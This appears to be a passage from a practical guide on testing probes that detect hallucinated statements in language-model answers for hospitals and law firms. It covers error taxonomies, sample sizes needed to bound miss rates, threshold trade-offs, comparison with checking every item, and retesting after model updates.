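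An observer is best suited to text that comes with a source, such as a summary of a patient's record or a contract, because it can check the text against the source. Checking facts about the world is harder because the observer must have learned them already. When Mrykhin and Malykh compared detectors of different sizes on trivia, the largest usually worked best, whichever model had written the answer. An open observer may therefore wrongly flag facts that only a stronger model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, has learned.

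Customers of closed models may lose less by not having access to hidden states than the comparisons with semantic entropy suggest. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined the signals available from a model's output into one detector and then added hidden states. AUC rose by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. Obeso and colleagues found much larger gains, but they compared their probes with single uncertainty scores. A customer should therefore build the best detector it can from the output alone, and add an observer only if that clearly improves detection on its own material.

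### Naming the errors and collecting local answers

Testing a probe starts with listing the errors that would do harm. *CuraView* (2026) sorts errors in clinical documents into seven types by risk. Direct conflicts with the patient's record, such as changing pneumonia to tuberculosis, are among the most dangerous. Invented events, such as an appendectomy the patient never had, are harder to confirm because nothing in the record contradicts them. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* gives a broader list that includes outdated facts, faulty reasoning and unsafe recommendations. A law firm could start with the list by Zhou and colleagues and add the errors its own courts punish.

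This list may already show that a probe is unsuitable. If the main danger is that the model leaves out an allergy or an exception to a rule, the organisation needs a different safeguard.

The next step is to collect answers from the model, prompt and software that staff will use. The questions should come from real work and keep its abbreviations and typing errors, because probes did worst on text in the style of clinical notes. At least two specialists should mark every false statement in the answers without seeing the probe's scores. If they checked only the statements the probe had flagged, they would not find the false ones it missed.

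The organisation should then divide the answers into two parts, one for choosing the threshold and one for the final test. All answers about the same patient or case should go in the same part. Otherwise, the final test may contain errors that the organisation already used to choose the threshold.

### How many false statements a test needs

Before looking at any scores, the organisation should decide what miss rate it can tolerate. The miss rate is the share of false statements that the probe does not flag, or 1 minus recall. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching all of *n* false statements is

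(1 − m)ⁿ

A probe with a 5% miss rate has a 5.1% chance of catching all of 58 false statements and a 4.8% chance of catching all of 59. If a probe catches 59 out of 59, we can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%. It would have to catch 299 out of 299 for us to conclude that its miss rate is below 1%.

A test of 59 examples is the smallest that can show this, but a probe with a true miss rate of only 1% would fail it almost half the time by missing at least one example. A larger test can allow a few misses and give the same assurance.

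| False statements in the test | Misses allowed | Chance that a probe with a 1% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% |

The organisation has to choose a row before the test, because adding more statements after a failure until the probe passes would give bad probes extra chances to pass.

The calculation assumes that each false statement is an independent trial. If the same wrong dose appears in 20 answers, it is closer to one trial than to 20. The result also applies only to the mix of errors in the test. A probe could pass by catching 55 invented references and four wrong doses, but four examples are far too few to estimate how often it misses wrong doses. The test therefore needs 59 examples of each type of error that requires its own guarantee.

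Most of the work is finding the false statements. If 10% of statements are false, the specialists have to check about 590 to find 59. The students who checked research claims for Fan and colleagues took five minutes per claim. At that pace, each specialist would need about 49 hours. In clinical notes with errors in 1.47% of sentences, the specialists would have to check about 4,000 sentences to find 59 with errors.

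The best published probe would almost certainly fail this test at its published threshold. With a recall of 71%, its chance of catching all 59 is about two in a billion. It would need a much lower threshold to have a realistic chance of passing.

### Setting the threshold and counting the extra work

A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. The LoRA probe's results on HealthBench allow a rough estimate of how many, if we assume that the scores of correct and false entities follow bell curves of the same width. The probe's AUC of 0.91 would then correspond to a recall of 72% at a 10% false positive rate, close to the 71% that Obeso and colleagues measured. Under the same assumption, catching 95% of the false entities would mean wrongly flagging about 41% of the correct ones.

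The table applies this to an answer with 60 entities, six of them false.

| Method | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Items to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, 10% false positive rate | 4.3 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 10 |
| Probe, 95% recall | 5.7 | 0.3 | 22.4 | 28 |
| Checking everything | 6 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Raising recall from 71% to 95% almost triples the reviewer's work. At five minutes per item, checking the flagged items would still take only about two hours and 20 minutes, compared with five hours for every item in the answer. But four in five warnings would be false, so the organisation should time real reviewers and count the errors they overlook, including those the probe flagged.

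The table also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they check. If they overlook one in ten flagged errors, the probe and reviewer together catch about 86% of errors, not 95%. The miss rate of the whole process is the one that matters to a patient or client.

A threshold that suits one kind of text may fail on another. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, the best threshold for a single model ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style. A hospital that uses a probe on both clinical notes and patients' questions should therefore set a separate threshold for each. The probes' scores were also far from real probabilities, with an average calibration error of 0.34. Rescaling the scores using labelled examples reduced the error to 0.135.

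### Comparing the probe with checking everything

A probe is worth using only if it beats checking every item. Suppose a hospital's system states 1,000 drug doses a month and 10% are wrong. A probe with 95% recall and a 41% false positive rate would flag about 460 doses and miss about five wrong ones. If a pharmacist needs a minute to look up each dose, checking only the flagged doses saves about nine hours a month. That is a poor reason to accept five wrong doses, especially since ordinary software could compare every dose with the hospital's formulary in seconds.

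A formulary lists the usual dose of lithium, but a clinician has to judge whether that dose suits a woman with acute mania who may be breastfeeding. A probe might help by flagging doubtful statements about the patient's situation. To find out, the hospital would have to include such statements in its test and count them separately from statements about doses.

Even a probe that passed the test would be a weak safeguard against invented cases in a legal brief. With a miss rate of 5%, it would catch all 14 invented cases in the *Flycatcher* brief only 49% of the time (0.95¹⁴). The lawyer has to look up all 60 citations anyway, which would take an hour at a minute each.

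Reading the 60 judgments to check that they support the argument would take the lawyer five hours, even at five minutes each. A probe could help the lawyer decide which to read first, but only if it detects both invented cases and real cases that don't support the argument, and none of the legal results above shows that a probe can do both.

A probe is most useful where looking something up is slow or impossible, such as when a doctor needs an answer during a consultation or a lawyer depends on a judgment that is missing from legal databases. In these situations, a probe that catches seven in ten errors is better than having no check.

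Software can also look up claims, but it makes mistakes too. The system in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) checks every claim in an answer against European cardiology guidelines and corrects the ones it rejects. An audit confirmed 284 hallucinations in the first drafts, and 32 final answers, or 1.7% of the total, still contained a real error. Experts judged 95% of the accepted claims to be clinically correct, which suggests the audit missed some errors.

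Fewer than half of this system's objections were correct, and two versions of the checker agreed only moderately with each other. A hospital should run this kind of checker and a probe on the same labelled answers before choosing between them. If they miss different errors, using both may be worthwhile.

### Testing again after each update

A passing test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. An update to the model changes its hidden states and the errors it makes, and a new prompt or a compressed copy of the model can also affect the probe. After each change, the organisation should run its test questions on the new system and have specialists label the new answers. It can't reuse the old answers, because they contain the old model's mistakes. If staff have used the test questions to improve the prompt or the probe, the next test needs new questions.

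Providers of closed models can change them without customers noticing. A customer should use a fixed version where the provider offers one, and regularly run the same small set of questions to detect changes. Between full tests, specialists should check a random sample of unflagged statements. If a larger share of them is false than the original test suggested, reviewers should go back to checking every item until the probe passes again.
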